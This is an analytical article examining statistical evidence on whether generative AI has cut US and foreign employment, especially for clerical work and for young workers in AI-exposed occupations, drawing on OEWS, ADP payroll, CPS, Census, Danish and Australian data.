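| | May 2024 | May 2025 | Change | |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer service representatives | 2,725,930 | 2,595,750 | −130,180 | −4.8% |
| Secretaries, except legal, medical and executive | 1,737,820 | 1,706,790 | −31,030 | −1.8% |
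| Wholesale and manufacturing sales representatives, non-technical | 1,266,860 | 1,238,190 | −28,670 | −2.3% |
| Graphic designers | 214,260 | 197,830 | −16,430 | −7.7% |
| Executive secretaries | 472,770 | 459,910 | −12,860 | −2.7% |
| Technical writers | 55,530 | 45,500 | −10,030 | −18.1% |
| Wholesale and manufacturing sales representatives, technical | 293,930 | 284,800 | −9,130 | −3.1% |
| Sales engineers | 56,690 | 51,790 | −4,900 | −8.6% |
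| Procurement clerks | 59,900 | 55,810 | −4,090 | −6.8% |
| Broadcast announcers and disc jockeys | 23,880 | 21,240 | −2,640 | −11.1% |
| Models | 5,350 | 3,780 | −1,570 | −29.3% |
| Interpreters and translators | 53,360 | 52,060 | −1,300 | −2.4% |
| Credit authorisers, checkers and clerks | 11,960 | 12,030 | +70 | +0.6% |
| Legal secretaries | 154,540 | 156,280 | +1,740 | +1.1% |
| Insurance sales agents | 469,480 | 479,100 | +9,620 | +2.0% |
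| Paralegals and legal assistants | 367,220 | 392,880 | +25,660 | +7.0% |
| Sales representatives of services | 1,189,330 | 1,256,010 | +66,680 | +5.6% |
| Medical secretaries | 830,760 | 961,610 | +130,850 | +15.8% |
| **All 18** | 9,989,570 | 9,971,360 | −18,210 | −0.2% |

Twelve occupations shrank and six grew. The number of customer service representatives fell by almost exactly as much as the number of medical secretaries rose, so leaving out just one of the two would change the result greatly.

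| Occupations counted | Change |
|---|---|
| All 18 | −0.2% |
| Without medical secretaries | −1.6% |
| Without customer service representatives | +1.5% |
| Without either | −0.3% |
| Without medical secretaries or sales representatives of services | −2.7% |
| All office and administrative support | −2.6% |

### Which jobs belong on the list

The Daily Herald leaves out medical secretaries because healthcare is booming. By the same reasoning, it should also leave out exposed occupations whose industries are shrinking. The Bureau of Labor Statistics had already expected the growth, projecting 35,300 more medical secretaries between 2024 and 2034. Its list was never meant to contain only jobs that AI would cut.

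The size of the increase is harder to explain. The number of doctors, nurses and other healthcare practitioners rose by 2.4% in the same year, so the number of medical secretaries grew more than six times as fast as the number of staff they support. Clinics may have started to report front-desk workers as medical secretaries instead of receptionists or customer service representatives. There is no direct evidence of this, though the number of receptionists fell by 54,000. If it happened, a tally that leaves out medical secretaries would count the reclassified workers as lost jobs.

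All three occupations belong to the Bureau's group for office and administrative support, so a change of title among them would not affect the group's total. For that reason, the fall in the total, of 465,000 jobs or 2.6%, is better evidence of a clerical decline than the figures for the 18 occupations. It could still overstate the decline if employers reclassified jobs into other groups, for instance by reporting customer service staff who sell things as sales representatives.

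About nine-tenths of the group's net loss came from clerical occupations outside the 18. Employers reported 82,000 fewer bookkeeping clerks (5.6%), 15,000 fewer insurance claims clerks (6.5%) and 8,000 fewer data entry keyers (6.1%). Adding these three and receptionists to the 18 changes the result from −0.2% to −1.4%. The Bureau had warned that its list was not exhaustive or definitive, and the list is a poor basis for a single headline figure because it includes models but omits bookkeepers.

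Several one-year changes are close to or larger than those the Bureau had projected for a decade. It projected 153,700 fewer customer service representatives by 2034, and OEWS shows 130,180 fewer after one year. It projected 30,800 fewer general secretaries, and OEWS shows 31,030 fewer. The number of medical secretaries rose by almost four times the projected increase. The projections also cover the self-employed, but that makes little difference for these jobs. Either the projections greatly underestimated both gains and losses, or part of the measured change comes from noise and from how employers report their staff.

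### Three years in one estimate

The May 2025 estimates pool six half-yearly panels, from November 2022 to May 2025. Suppose an occupation has 100,000 workers until 2024, loses 30% of them before the 2025 surveys and then stays at 70,000. If the Bureau simply averaged three years of reports, the estimates would be:

| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True number | 100,000 | 70,000 | 70,000 | 70,000 |
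| Three-year average | 100,000 | 90,000 | 80,000 | 70,000 |
| Change in the average | – | −10% | −11% | −12.5% |

Only a third of the loss would appear in the year it happened. The estimates would keep falling for two years after the job losses stopped, with the steepest fall in the second year.

Since May 2021 the Bureau has used a model called MB3, which reduces this delay but does not remove it. *Model-based estimates for the Occupational Employment Statistics program* (Dey, Piccone and Miller, 2019) explains the method. The model takes total employment from recent unemployment-insurance records, so its estimates soon reflect a firm shrinking or closing, but they are slower to reflect a change in the mix of occupations.

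If an establishment has answered the survey in the past three years and has not changed much since, the model uses that answer, however old it is. It fills in the other establishments from similar ones, giving recent answers more weight. All else being equal, an answer from the newest panel has a weight of 1 and one from the oldest has 1/6. If the weights fall in equal steps, the two panels from the third year carry just over half the total weight, so the 30% loss would appear as about 16% among the establishments filled in this way. Among those for which the model uses their own answers, it would appear as about 10%.

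An old survey response can also make job cuts in one occupation look as if they were spread across several. Suppose an insurer reported 100 employees in November 2022, including 40 claims clerks. By 2025 it has dismissed 20 of the clerks and employs 80 people. The model treats a firm as unchanged if the size it reported is within 50% of its current size, so it applies the old mix and counts 40% of the 80 employees as clerks. It therefore estimates 32 clerks instead of 20, a fall of 20% rather than the actual 50%. The estimate for all other employees drops from 60 to 48, although none of them left.

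The pooling also makes the 2025 fall hard to date. As with the programmers, the change from the May 2024 estimate mainly reflects the difference between the two newest panels and the two they replaced, from November 2021 and May 2022. If all panels counted equally, the new pair must show about 390,000 fewer customer service representatives than the old pair, or roughly 14%. Those jobs could have disappeared at any time in the three years between the two pairs, including the months before ChatGPT was released.

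Longer comparisons have the same difficulty. The Daily Herald measured changes from the May 2022 estimate, the last before ChatGPT's release, and found the largest fall (26.2%) among credit authorisers, checkers and clerks. That fall was only about 4,300 jobs, and the May 2022 estimate pooled reports going back to November 2019, before the pandemic. In the latest year the number of these workers rose slightly.

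### What the Bureau says about comparing years

The Bureau has long cautioned against using the survey to track change. In its *Frequently Asked Questions*, as archived in 2017, it acknowledged that pooling "limits the usefulness of OES data for time series analysis" (OES was the survey's earlier name). That was before MB3, but the problem remains. Dey and colleagues describe a research project that recommended a new estimation method and a new sample design to make comparisons between years easier. The Bureau adopted the method, but it still collects the sample over three years. California's Employment Development Department, which publishes the state's figures, says in *OEWS Wages* that comparing one period with another "is not encouraged".

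Comparisons that start before 2021 are the riskiest. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wage Statistics* history, the survey moved to the 2018 SOC between 2019 and 2021, using a hybrid of the old and new occupation lists during the transition, and switched to the MB3 estimation method in 2021. The May 2024 and May 2025 estimates use the same occupation codes and estimation method, so neither change can explain the fall in clerical jobs between them. Problems with Colorado's employment records may have affected the 2024 national figures, but the Bureau expected any effect to be marginal.

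The survey's omission of the self-employed matters most for occupations such as graphic design and translation, where freelancing is common. If a publisher replaces its freelance designers with AI, the survey's count of designers does not change.

### Clerical work before and after the pandemic

Clerical employment has been shrinking for decades, so a fall in one year is not necessarily new. The labour economist Gad Levanon tested whether the trend had changed by comparing OEWS data for 2015–2019 with data for 2023–2025. To separate occupations from the industries that employ them, he estimated a regression of the form

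growth of occupation o in industry i = occupation effect + industry effect + error

The occupation effect measures how fast an occupation grew compared with the average job, after allowing for its industries. These are some of his results, in percent a year:

| | 2015–2019 | 2023–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Customer service representatives | +3.2 | −4.2 |
| Information and record clerks | +0.8 | −4.4 |
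| Supervisors of office workers | +1.2 | −2.4 |
| Secretaries | −2.5 | +0.9 |
| Art and design workers | +2.8 | −2.7 |
| Human resources specialists | +6.6 | +1.6 |
| Engineers | +1.6 | +2.9 |
| Lawyers | +1.8 | +2.5 |

Several large clerical occupations had been growing faster than average, then fell well behind. This reversal is the strongest evidence in the OEWS data that something new has happened to clerical work. Levanon also found that the overall clerical decline was almost the same after adjusting for industry (4.8% instead of 5.0%), so it did not come mainly from trouble in the industries that employ clerks.

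The number of secretaries seems to have recovered. Levanon suggests that earlier technology had already removed their routine tasks, leaving work that needs more judgement, though he concedes that he came up with this explanation after seeing the result. Growth in the number of medical secretaries is a simpler explanation. In the year to May 2025, the number of secretaries of all kinds rose by 2.8%, but without medical secretaries it fell by 1.8%.

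The two periods are also less separate than they look. Levanon left out the years between 2019 and 2023 to avoid the pandemic, but the May 2023 estimates pool reports from November 2020 onwards. If firms hired extra customer service staff while more people were shopping from home, the later fall would partly be a return to normal. As with Crane and Soto's coders, adjusting for industry would not remove this effect. A smaller flaw is that Levanon describes the earlier period as using only the old code list, when the published May 2019 estimates already used the hybrid.

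Levanon considers his figures a minimum because they include little data from 2025 and none from 2026, when more firms were using AI. They are a minimum for losses caused by recent AI, but the delay in the data also means that losses from before ChatGPT appear in later figures. The delay could therefore overstate AI's effect as well as understate it. Levanon accepts that offshoring or a change of job title could produce the same pattern, and that his method can't show when generative AI began to matter.

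### How exposure scores are built

The Bureau used its own judgement to choose the 18 occupations on its list. Most researchers instead choose occupations by exposure scores, which are based either on judgements of what AI could do or on records of what people use it for. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories* (2026) describes five of these scores.

Felten, Raj and Seamans asked survey respondents whether ten uses of AI were related to the abilities that workers need, as listed in O*NET. Eloundou and colleagues asked instead whether a language model could at least halve the time a task takes. Both human experts and GPT-4 made these ratings. Some tasks qualified only with extra software built around the model, so the researchers calculated the score in three ways:

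exposure = share of tasks directly exposed + λ × share exposed only with extra software

where λ is 0, ½ or 1. Suppose a claims clerk has ten equally important tasks. A language model could speed up four by itself and another four with extra software. Her occupation scores 0.4, 0.6 or 0.8, depending on λ. Eisfeldt and colleagues used a similar method with λ at ½, but had GPT-3.5 rate the tasks.

The other two scores are based on real conversations with AI. Massenkoff and McCrory, at Anthropic, matched work-related uses of the company's Claude models to O*NET tasks and gave more weight to uses that automate a task than to uses that help a person do it. Tomlinson and colleagues, at Microsoft, matched conversations with the company's Copilot assistant to broader work activities and accounted for how often the AI succeeded. Neither score records who was using the AI. If a shopkeeper asks Claude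 to reconcile her accounts, the conversation can raise the score for bookkeepers even if no bookkeeper has ever used Claude.

The Bureau combined all five into a composite for 831 occupations:

1. It converted each score into a percentile rank, the share of occupations with a lower score.
2. It estimated the missing ranks, about 5% of the total, from the other scores and the occupation's broad group.
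3. It took the median of the three ranks based on judgement, and the median of the two based on use.
4. It used a clustering algorithm to sort occupations by those two medians into low, moderate, high and very high exposure.

If the claims clerk's occupation ranked at 0.9, 0.7 and 0.6 on the three judged scores and at 0.8 and 0.4 on the two observed ones, its medians would be 0.7 and 0.6. The composite is less sensitive than any one score to an odd choice by a single research team. But ranks only compare occupations with each other, so every occupation could keep the same rank even if AI became twice as capable at every task. The judged scores are also based on AI no better than what was available in mid-2023, which is now far out of date.

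Two leading exposure scores agree on only about half of the most exposed employment, so a researcher who switches from one to the other may be studying a largely different set of workers.

### Whether exposed occupations shrink

Levanon compared AI exposure scores with employment growth between 2023 and 2025 for 29 groups of white-collar occupations. The correlation was +0.28 for Felten and colleagues' score and +0.05 for Eloundou and colleagues' score, but both should have been negative if high exposure meant that AI was likely to replace workers. The Felten score is high for managers, analysts and lawyers, whose numbers mostly grew, and middling for the occupations that shrank. The Eloundou score is near the top of its range for some clerical work, but also for much of the professional work that grew.

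Levanon concludes that the scores do not work as predictors of job loss, and that studies which use them and find no effect of AI may only have tested a bad measure. His correlations are too imprecise to prove that the scores do not work. If the 29 groups are treated as a random sample, the true correlation could easily lie between −0.1 and +0.6 for the Felten score, and between −0.3 and +0.4 for the Eloundou score. Leaving out manual occupations, which tend to score low, also makes any relationship harder to detect. Broad groups also hide opposite changes within them, such as a fall in the number of programmers and a rise in the number of developers.

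A more basic reply is that the scores measure how much of a job AI could change and are not forecasts of job losses. The Bureau of Labor Statistics says this of its composite score, which does not distinguish between AI that replaces workers and AI that assists them. Levanon notes that Eloundou and colleagues acknowledge the same limitation. If AI now drafts a manager's reports and reads a claims clerk's forms, both jobs may deserve a high score, though only the clerk's is at risk.

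On this view, the correlation can be near zero even when AI displaces a good many workers. Suppose ten equally exposed occupations are the same size. AI cuts employment by 5% in five of them. In the other five, it lowers the price of services enough that demand grows and employment rises by 5%. Total employment in the ten occupations does not change, so a comparison with unexposed jobs would find no effect, even though one exposed worker in forty has lost a job. The reply therefore defends the scores as measures of change in work but agrees with Levanon that they are a poor test for displacement.

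The Daily Herald reports that Goldman Sachs economists distinguished occupations where AI could substitute for workers from those where it would assist them. Job openings had fallen below pre-pandemic levels in the first group and declined more gradually in the second. This fits displacement by AI better than it fits a general hiring slowdown, though someone still has to judge which occupations belong in which group.

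Levanon proposes a different criterion, codifiability. By this criterion, a job is vulnerable if others can specify and check its output without relying much on the worker's judgement or responsibility. This fits the fall in bookkeepers and the growth in managers, but he developed the idea from the same data. He has therefore made predictions, including that the numbers of claims adjusters, compensation specialists and cost estimators will begin to fall within two to three years. Claims adjusters are a weak test, because the Bureau already projects 18,200 fewer of them by 2034. The other two are better tests, provided that employers keep reporting the same jobs under the same titles.

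## Young workers in exposed jobs: payroll, survey and register evidence

A count of everyone in an exposed occupation can hide a loss of jobs among its youngest workers, as the national count of telephone operators did in the 1930s. Several teams of economists have therefore used payroll files, household surveys, government registers and job advertisements to study whether AI has reduced work for early-career workers. Their estimates range from a 19% shortfall to no effect.

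### A payroll company's records

The 19% comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, a Stanford study by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) that first appeared in August 2025 and was revised a year later. They used records from ADP, a payroll company whose clients employ over 26 million Americans. Their main sample covers 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees a month, from January 2021 to June 2026. They sorted occupations into five groups by Eloundou and colleagues' exposure score and tracked employment in each group for six age bands.

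| | Change, November 2022 to June 2026 |
|---|---|
| Ages 22–25, two most exposed groups | −11% |
| Ages 22–25, other three groups | +10% |
| Ages 22–25, all occupations | −2% |
| All ages, most exposed group | +4% |
| All ages, all occupations | +6% |

Young workers' employment in the exposed groups fell from 100 to 89. If it had kept pace with the rest, it would have risen to 110, and 89 is 19% less than that. By the same measure, the shortfall was 15% in July 2025. Experienced workers show no comparable gap. Because 22- to 25-year-olds make up less than a tenth of the sample, their losses barely affect the totals.

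Most of the change came from hiring. Departures became less common among young workers in both exposed and unexposed jobs. The number of 22- to 25-year-olds in a job responds quickly to hiring because about a quarter of them turn 26 each year. In jobs that people enter after university, few 21-year-olds are already employed to take their place, so the number depends heavily on new recruits. A general slowdown in hiring could therefore produce such a gap even if AI had no effect. But Brynjolfsson and colleagues found a similar gap in jobs that need no degree, and among 18- to 21-year-olds.

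Allowing for the share of graduates in each occupation halved the gap between the most and least exposed groups, from 18 percentage points to 9. Something other than AI may have hurt young graduates, such as schooling lost in the pandemic. Or AI may have affected graduates more because it is good at the kind of knowledge that universities teach.

The best evidence that AI is involved is that young workers' employment fell in occupations whose tasks people hand over to Claude, but had no clear relationship with the use of Claude to assist workers. Neither interest rates nor remote work would obviously produce that pattern.

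### From a job title to an exposure group

ADP has over 7,000 standardised job titles, such as "plant documentation control specialist". Its research team assigns each a 2010 SOC code using job descriptions, industry and location. The exposure scores use the 2018 SOC, so Brynjolfsson and colleagues had to use a crosswalk to convert between the two.

Some of the resulting counts look odd. The largest occupation in the middle exposure group is taxi drivers and chauffeurs, ahead of registered nurses and shop assistants. ADP's clients are unlikely to employ that many full-time chauffeurs, so the code probably includes many people whose title is just "driver". This mistake would matter little here, because lorry drivers are in the same exposure group. Sorting more than 600 occupations into five groups hides many such errors, as does combining programmers with developers.

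Missing job titles are a bigger problem, since about 30% of records have none. The researchers fill each gap with the worker's most recent occupation code or, if there isn't one, the next code, and drop the records they can't fill. For 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed group, employment falls by 12% when they do both, 7% when they fill gaps but keep the remaining records, and 8% when they do neither. The authors conclude that this choice does not drive their findings, and employment does fall in all three cases.

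The second step probably exaggerates the fall, though. It can give a record from November 2022 a code from a later month, but there are no later codes for records from June 2026, the last month of data. The step therefore adds more people to the starting count than to the final one. If it does so equally in exposed and unexposed jobs, it doesn't affect the gap between them.

New job titles could also create a false gap. If an insurer gave new recruits a different title from its older claims clerks, and that title was coded to a less exposed group, young workers would seem to disappear from exposed jobs while older ones stayed. Brynjolfsson and colleagues checked that workers were not switching between exposure groups more often than before, but that test misses recruits hired under the new title. Still, the less exposed groups consist largely of manual, care and shop work, so enough retitling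 to produce the gap seems unlikely.

### Firms that come and go

ADP gains and loses clients, so a raw count of its records would jump whenever a large company signed up. To prevent this, the researchers kept only firms with records in every month. Employment at those firms grew by 6.3% between November 2022 and June 2026. Without the restriction, employment in the data fell by 3.7%, while national payroll employment grew by 3.1%. The restriction also excludes firms that closed and any founded after January 2021. The gap for young workers looks similar with or without the restriction.

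Young people in exposed occupations might also happen to work for firms that were shrinking for other reasons. To test this, the researchers compared exposure groups inside the same firm, with a model that in simplified form is

log(expected young employment) = exposure-and-month effect + firm-and-exposure effect + firm-and-month effect

The last term removes anything that changes all of a firm's young employment in the same proportion. If an insurer cuts its young claims clerks and young cleaners by 10% each, none of the decline counts as an effect of exposure. If it cuts the clerks by 20% and the cleaners by 10%, employment of clerks falls by 11% relative to that of cleaners (0.80 ÷ 0.90 = 0.89).

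The table gives the results for 22- to 25-year-olds, relative to the least exposed group.

| | Most exposed group | Second most exposed group |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 version | −11% | −10% |
| August 2026 version, same rules for choosing firms | −5% | −12% |
| August 2026 version, looser rules | −7% | −11% |

The −5% is not statistically significant. The estimate for the most exposed group halved even though the new version covers eleven more months, during which the raw gap grew. The researchers improved their crosswalk and began to fill in missing codes between the two versions, so part of the first result probably depended on occupation coding. In their summary, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), they accept that this sensitivity raises legitimate questions about the cause of the pattern and how far it applies to the wider economy.

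### ADP's clients and the rest of the country

The American Community Survey allows a national comparison up to 2024. The table shows young workers' employment growth from 2022 to 2024 in the most exposed group minus that in the least exposed group, in percentage points.

| | ADP | American Community Survey |
|---|---|---|
| Professional, information and financial services | −23.1 | −21.3 |
| Goods-producing industries | −3.7 | +5.7 |
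| Trade, transport and utilities | −10.9 | −4.9 |
| Education, health and public administration | −7.4 | +24.5 |
| Leisure and other services | −8.0 | −1.5 |
| All sectors | −13.2 | −1.9 |

The two sources nearly agree about professional, information and financial services, and disagree most about education, health and public administration. The latter sector accounts for 16% of young workers in ADP's data, compared with 24% nationally, but this difference in sector mix is not the main reason the sources disagree. By a rough calculation, weighting ADP's sectors to match the national mix would shrink its overall gap only from about 13 points to 11.

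Most of the difference must therefore arise within sectors. ADP's clients may not be typical of their sectors, since they are larger than average and all of them survived. Occupation coding may also contribute. In 2022, 66% of the women aged 22 to 25 in the ADP sample were in the two most exposed groups, compared with 41% in the Community Survey, which is a big difference to attribute entirely to the choice of firms. The survey also has a problem, because the Census Bureau revised its population weights in 2024. Without weights, the survey's gap widens from 1.9 points to 4.2.

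### Young workers in the monthly survey

The CPS is more up to date but much smaller. Since 2021, its monthly samples have included between 23 and 48 software developers aged 22 to 25, so researchers have to combine many occupations.

Dominski and Lee (2025), in *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes*, treated everyone under 30 as one group. Between early 2023 and early 2026, employment in this group fell by about 9% on average in the quarter of occupations where exposure to AI had increased most, and rose by 3% in the quarter where it had increased least.

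Meng and Chen (2026), in *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence*, used CPS data up to September 2026 to compare workers aged 22 to 25 in exposed occupations with those in other occupations. They then subtracted the same difference for workers aged 30 to 49. By this measure, young workers in exposed jobs were about 12% behind. When they instead gave every combination of occupation, state and month equal weight, the shortfall was 2% and statistically indistinguishable from zero.

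The two results come from the same survey but disagree because they make different comparisons. The first calculation counts workers, so it is the better guide to how many openings young people have lost, although a few large occupations can sway it. The second gives every combination of occupation and state equal weight, so a tiny occupation in Wyoming counts as much as customer service in California. It also leaves out any combination with no young worker in the sample, so an occupation that loses its last young respondent in a state drops out instead of registering as a fall.

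Using the CPS, Sarah Eckhardt and Nathan Goldschlag found in 2025 that unemployment had risen less in the more exposed occupations, according to Kolko's 2026 review for Brookings. Three of their five exposure measures showed no detectable difference between more and less exposed workers, and two showed a small one of 0.2 or 0.3 percentage points, as Noahpinion reports in *AI and jobs, again*. SIEPR, a Stanford research institute, extended the analysis to 2026 and found that the unemployment rate had risen since 2022 by 0.77 points for the most exposed fifth of workers and by 0.85 points for the least exposed.

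In Anthropic's *Labor market impacts of AI*, Massenkoff and McCrory (2026) compared unemployment among the most exposed quarter of workers with unemployment among the 30% whose tasks hardly appear in Claude's usage data. The gap between the two groups had not changed significantly since ChatGPT's release. Massenkoff and McCrory estimate that their test could detect a difference of about one percentage point.

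Such a test could easily miss a loss as large as the one in the ADP study. Suppose 22- to 25-year-olds are a tenth of all exposed workers and a fifth of their jobs disappear, which is 2% of exposed employment. If a third of the people affected were unemployed and had last worked in an exposed occupation, the unemployment rate for exposed occupations would rise by less than 0.7 points. People who had never had a job would not be counted in that rate. So the unemployment studies and the ADP study disagree mainly because they measure different outcomes, and partly because most of the unemployment figures combine all ages.

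Hiring data from the same survey come closer to ADP's result. Massenkoff and McCrory found that the rate at which 22- to 25-year-olds started jobs in exposed occupations was on average 14% lower after ChatGPT's release than in 2022. There was no such fall for workers over 25. The result is barely statistically significant, and it relies on new jobs, which CPS coders classify afresh and often wrongly.

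### Wage records without occupations

The Census Bureau's linked wage records give a worker's age and industry but not occupation, so researchers score each industry's exposure to AI by the occupations it typically employs. If an insurer gives its claims clerks new job titles, its industry stays the same, so the change cannot show up as a decline in employment in these data.

In 21 states with long records, Meng and Chen found that employment of 22- to 24-year-olds fell by about 13% in exposed industries between 2022 and the end of 2025, and rose by about 9% in others. Employment of the younger group fell 16% relative to that of workers aged 35 to 44. This is good evidence that the gap in ADP's payroll data is not due only to ADP's job titles or its choice of clients.

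The shortfall is weaker evidence about AI, because Meng and Chen found similar shortfalls of 15% and 18% when they applied the same calculation to the downturns of 2001 and 2008–09. Older workers in exposed industries also lost jobs in those downturns, which has not happened this time, but young workers can evidently fall behind in these industries without generative AI. Tucker (2026), a Census Bureau economist, also found less early-career hiring in exposed industries straight after ChatGPT's release. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026) notes that, after adjustment, some of these trends may have begun before the release.

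### The index of occupational mix

The Budget Lab at Yale, a policy research centre, takes a broader approach and asks how fast the whole workforce is redistributing itself among occupations. Datamation's *AI Hasn't Dented US Jobs, Yale Budget Lab Study Finds* identifies its measure as a dissimilarity index, which has the standard form

D = ½ Σ |sᵢ(later) − sᵢ(earlier)|

where sᵢ is the share of workers in occupation i and the vertical bars mean that falls count as positive numbers. The sum is halved because a worker who changes occupation lowers one share and raises another. D is therefore the smallest share of workers who would have to change occupation to restore the old mix.

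In this example, an economy has three occupations and a million workers. The counts are in thousands.

| | Before | Real shift | New titles only | Less hiring everywhere | New tasks, same titles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claims clerks | 300 | 250 | 250 | 270 | 300 |
| Customer service representatives | 300 | 310 | 350 | 270 | 300 |
| Nurses | 400 | 440 | 400 | 360 | 400 |
| Index | – | 5% | 5% | 0% | 0% |

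In the real shift, the shares go from 30%, 30% and 40% to 25%, 31% and 44%. The changes of 5, 1 and 4 points add up to 10, and the index is half of that, 5. It is also 5 if the insurer only renames 50,000 clerks. If every occupation recruits less and shrinks by a tenth, 100,000 jobs disappear but the shares stay the same, so the index is zero. It is also zero if software takes over the clerks' typing and they spend the time on something else.

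Sampling and coding errors tend to push the index up, because it adds up the sizes of rises and falls, so they don't cancel out. A change in the list of occupation codes would also push it up.

In Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse—for now*, the Yale researchers report that the occupational mix changed slightly faster in the 33 months after ChatGPT's release than it had after the arrival of computers and the internet, but that the faster change had begun before ChatGPT. The share of workers in highly exposed jobs stayed steady. A later report from the Yale lab again described a largely stable labour market, according to Fortune (2026).

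The Yale researchers say that their method would detect a large disruption but could miss a small one. The ADP result would count as small. If 22- to 25-year-olds are a tenth of all workers and half of them are in exposed occupations, a 19% shortfall in that half amounts to about 1% of the workforce. Even if all the people affected took less exposed jobs, the index would rise by only about one percentage point over three and a half years. If older workers filled the vacancies, it would not rise at all. The Yale and ADP results therefore differ largely because ADP's has more detail on age.

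### Danish workers who use AI

All these American studies infer AI's effect from the kind of job people do. *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) uses Danish data on who had adopted AI. It links a survey of 25,000 workers in 11 highly exposed occupations, including marketing, IT support and teaching, to monthly government records up to December 2024.

Humlum and Vestergaard used difference-in-differences, which subtracts the change among people who did not adopt chatbots from the change among those who did. If adopters' earnings rose by 4% and other workers' by 3.5%, the estimated effect would be 0.5%. They found no effect on earnings or recorded hours, either for workers or for whole workplaces, and could rule out effects larger than 2%.

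An earlier version of the paper emphasised how small the effects were. The 2026 version keeps that result but focuses more on what changed. Most employers in these occupations had introduced chatbots, and staff had new tasks such as overseeing AI output. Workers who had adopted chatbots were also moving into better-paid occupations where the tools are more useful, though too few had moved to raise average earnings.

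The main Danish result is based on earnings and hours, which don't depend on job titles, so new titles cannot distort it. The finding that workers who adopted AI moved into better-paid occupations is less certain, because the records could look the same if employers only gave those workers grander titles for the same work.

Meng and Chen note that the Danish study found no early-career decline linked to AI adoption, so a lack of age detail does not explain why its results differ from ADP's. Timing explains only part of the difference, because ADP's gap was already about 13 points by the end of 2024, when the Danish records stop.

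The choice of comparison probably matters more. The Danish study compares users with non-users in exposed occupations, whereas the ADP study compares exposed occupations with unexposed ones. If every marketing agency in Denmark, including those not yet using AI, recruited fewer graduates because it expected AI to do its junior work, users and non-users would fare alike and the estimated effect would be zero. Danish employers may also have behaved differently from American ones, and these data cannot separate the two explanations.

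### Slower growth in Australia

The Australian evidence covers workers of all ages and shows a smaller gap. *AI and employment in Australia* (2026), a report from the country's employment department (DEWR), shows that employment grew by 5.6% in the most exposed fifth of occupations and by 9.5% in the least exposed fifth between November 2022 and February 2026. By the measure that gives a 19% gap for young Americans, the most exposed occupations were 3.6% behind (105.6 ÷ 109.5 = 0.964).

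Many of the most exposed jobs, such as filing clerks and keyboard operators, had been declining long before ChatGPT. DEWR therefore used a statistical model of 355 occupations to test whether employment growth had departed from its earlier trend. By February 2026, employment in an occupation one standard deviation more exposed than average was about 2% lower than the trend implied.

That estimate is no longer statistically significant with either of two alternative exposure measures, or when DEWR leaves the pandemic out of the earlier period. The pandemic may matter because office work held up well while restaurants and shops were closed. If it raised the earlier trend of exposed occupations by half a percentage point a year, the trend would be about 1.6% too high by February 2026, which is most of the estimated effect.

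In Australia, employment of people aged 20 to 24 has grown slightly faster than that of older workers since ChatGPT's release, and the occupational mix of young workers has not been changing unusually fast. These figures don't separate exposed from unexposed jobs, so they don't contradict the ADP study, in which total employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by only 2%. DEWR also cites a study of linked Australian records by Gross (2026), which found some signs of lower hiring among younger workers in exposed occupations.

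### Job advertisements and the starting date

Job advertisements should respond to a change in hiring sooner than employment does. They are less reliable as a count of jobs, because employers sometimes advertise posts they have little intention of filling, and AI has made advertisements easier to write. The companies that collect advertisements also revise their past data, which can change a trend even when it improves the data. Lightcast, for example, promised that its recoding of old British advertisements would bring "greater recognition of newer roles".

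Suppose a collector of job advertisements has 1,000 under "programmer" in each of 2021 and 2025. A better coding system then reclassifies 20 of the 2021 advertisements and 200 of the 2025 ones because they were for new kinds of AI work. The old series is flat, while the revised one falls 18%, from 980 to 800. The revised series is probably more accurate, but the whole difference between the two comes from occupation coding.

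Research based on online profiles can have a similar difficulty. Lambert and Schindler (2026) used profiles and job advertisements and found that remote work explained much of the apparent effect of AI on junior hiring. Brynjolfsson and colleagues ran nearly the same calculation on ADP's records. When they included both factors in the model, the effect of AI exposure grew and that of remote work mostly disappeared. The two teams studied different populations and defined junior staff differently. ADP's records give a worker's age, while the company that supplied the profiles classifies roles by seniority.

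Job advertisements raise a more basic objection about timing. According to Kolko's review, Iscenko and Millet (2026) found that advertisements fell further in exposed occupations, but that the fall began in 2022, before ChatGPT's release. They consider rising interest rates a better explanation. Frank and colleagues (2026) found similar results.

ADP's records also show employment in exposed jobs falling relative to other jobs before ChatGPT, but most of that early decline reversed a pandemic boom. By mid-2020, young workers' employment in the most exposed occupations had risen about 13 percentage points relative to the least exposed, compared with 2018–19. It has since fallen about 30 points. The first 13 brought it back to its 2018–19 level by November 2022. The other 17 came afterwards, and the gap kept widening after interest rates began to fall. AI cannot have caused the part of the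 decline that came before ChatGPT, but the end of the pandemic boom does not explain why the decline continued for another three and a half years.

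## Asking employers why they cut jobs: offshoring then, AI now

Payroll records can show that employers are hiring fewer young people in jobs exposed to AI, but neither these records nor official counts of occupations show why. Journalists and politicians therefore often cite tallies of layoffs that employers attribute to AI. American statisticians used a similar method in the 2000s, when people worried that companies were sending work abroad. Employers' answers accounted for far fewer lost jobs than economists later linked to foreign trade.

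### Two counts of jobs lost to trade

From 2004 the government asked employers who made large layoffs whether they had moved the work elsewhere. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Extended Mass Layoffs in 2011* (2012) describes the procedure:

1. State agencies searched unemployment-insurance records for employers whose workers had filed at least 50 new claims within five weeks.
2. An analyst contacted each employer, checked that the layoff had lasted more than 30 days, and asked how many workers had lost their jobs and why.
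3. Unless the reason was seasonal work or a vacation, the analyst asked whether the company had moved work to another of its own sites or to a different company.
4. If it had, the analyst asked whether the new location was outside the United States and how many of the layoffs resulted from the move.

From 2004 to 2011, employers attributed an average of 11,000 job losses a year to moving work abroad, according to the Congressional Research Service. Later studies linked rising imports from China to the loss of about 76,000 American manufacturing jobs a year, nearly seven times as many.

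The trade economists did not ask employers anything. They compared industries, using a calculation that in simplified form is

change in employment in industry i = a + b × (growth of imports in industry i) + error

Suppose furniture and printing each employ 100,000 people. Imports take another 10% of the furniture market and none of the printing market. If furniture then loses 15% of its jobs and printing loses 5%, the calculation attributes the difference, 10,000 furniture jobs, to imports. The result is the same whether the furniture makers dismissed people, stopped hiring or went out of business.

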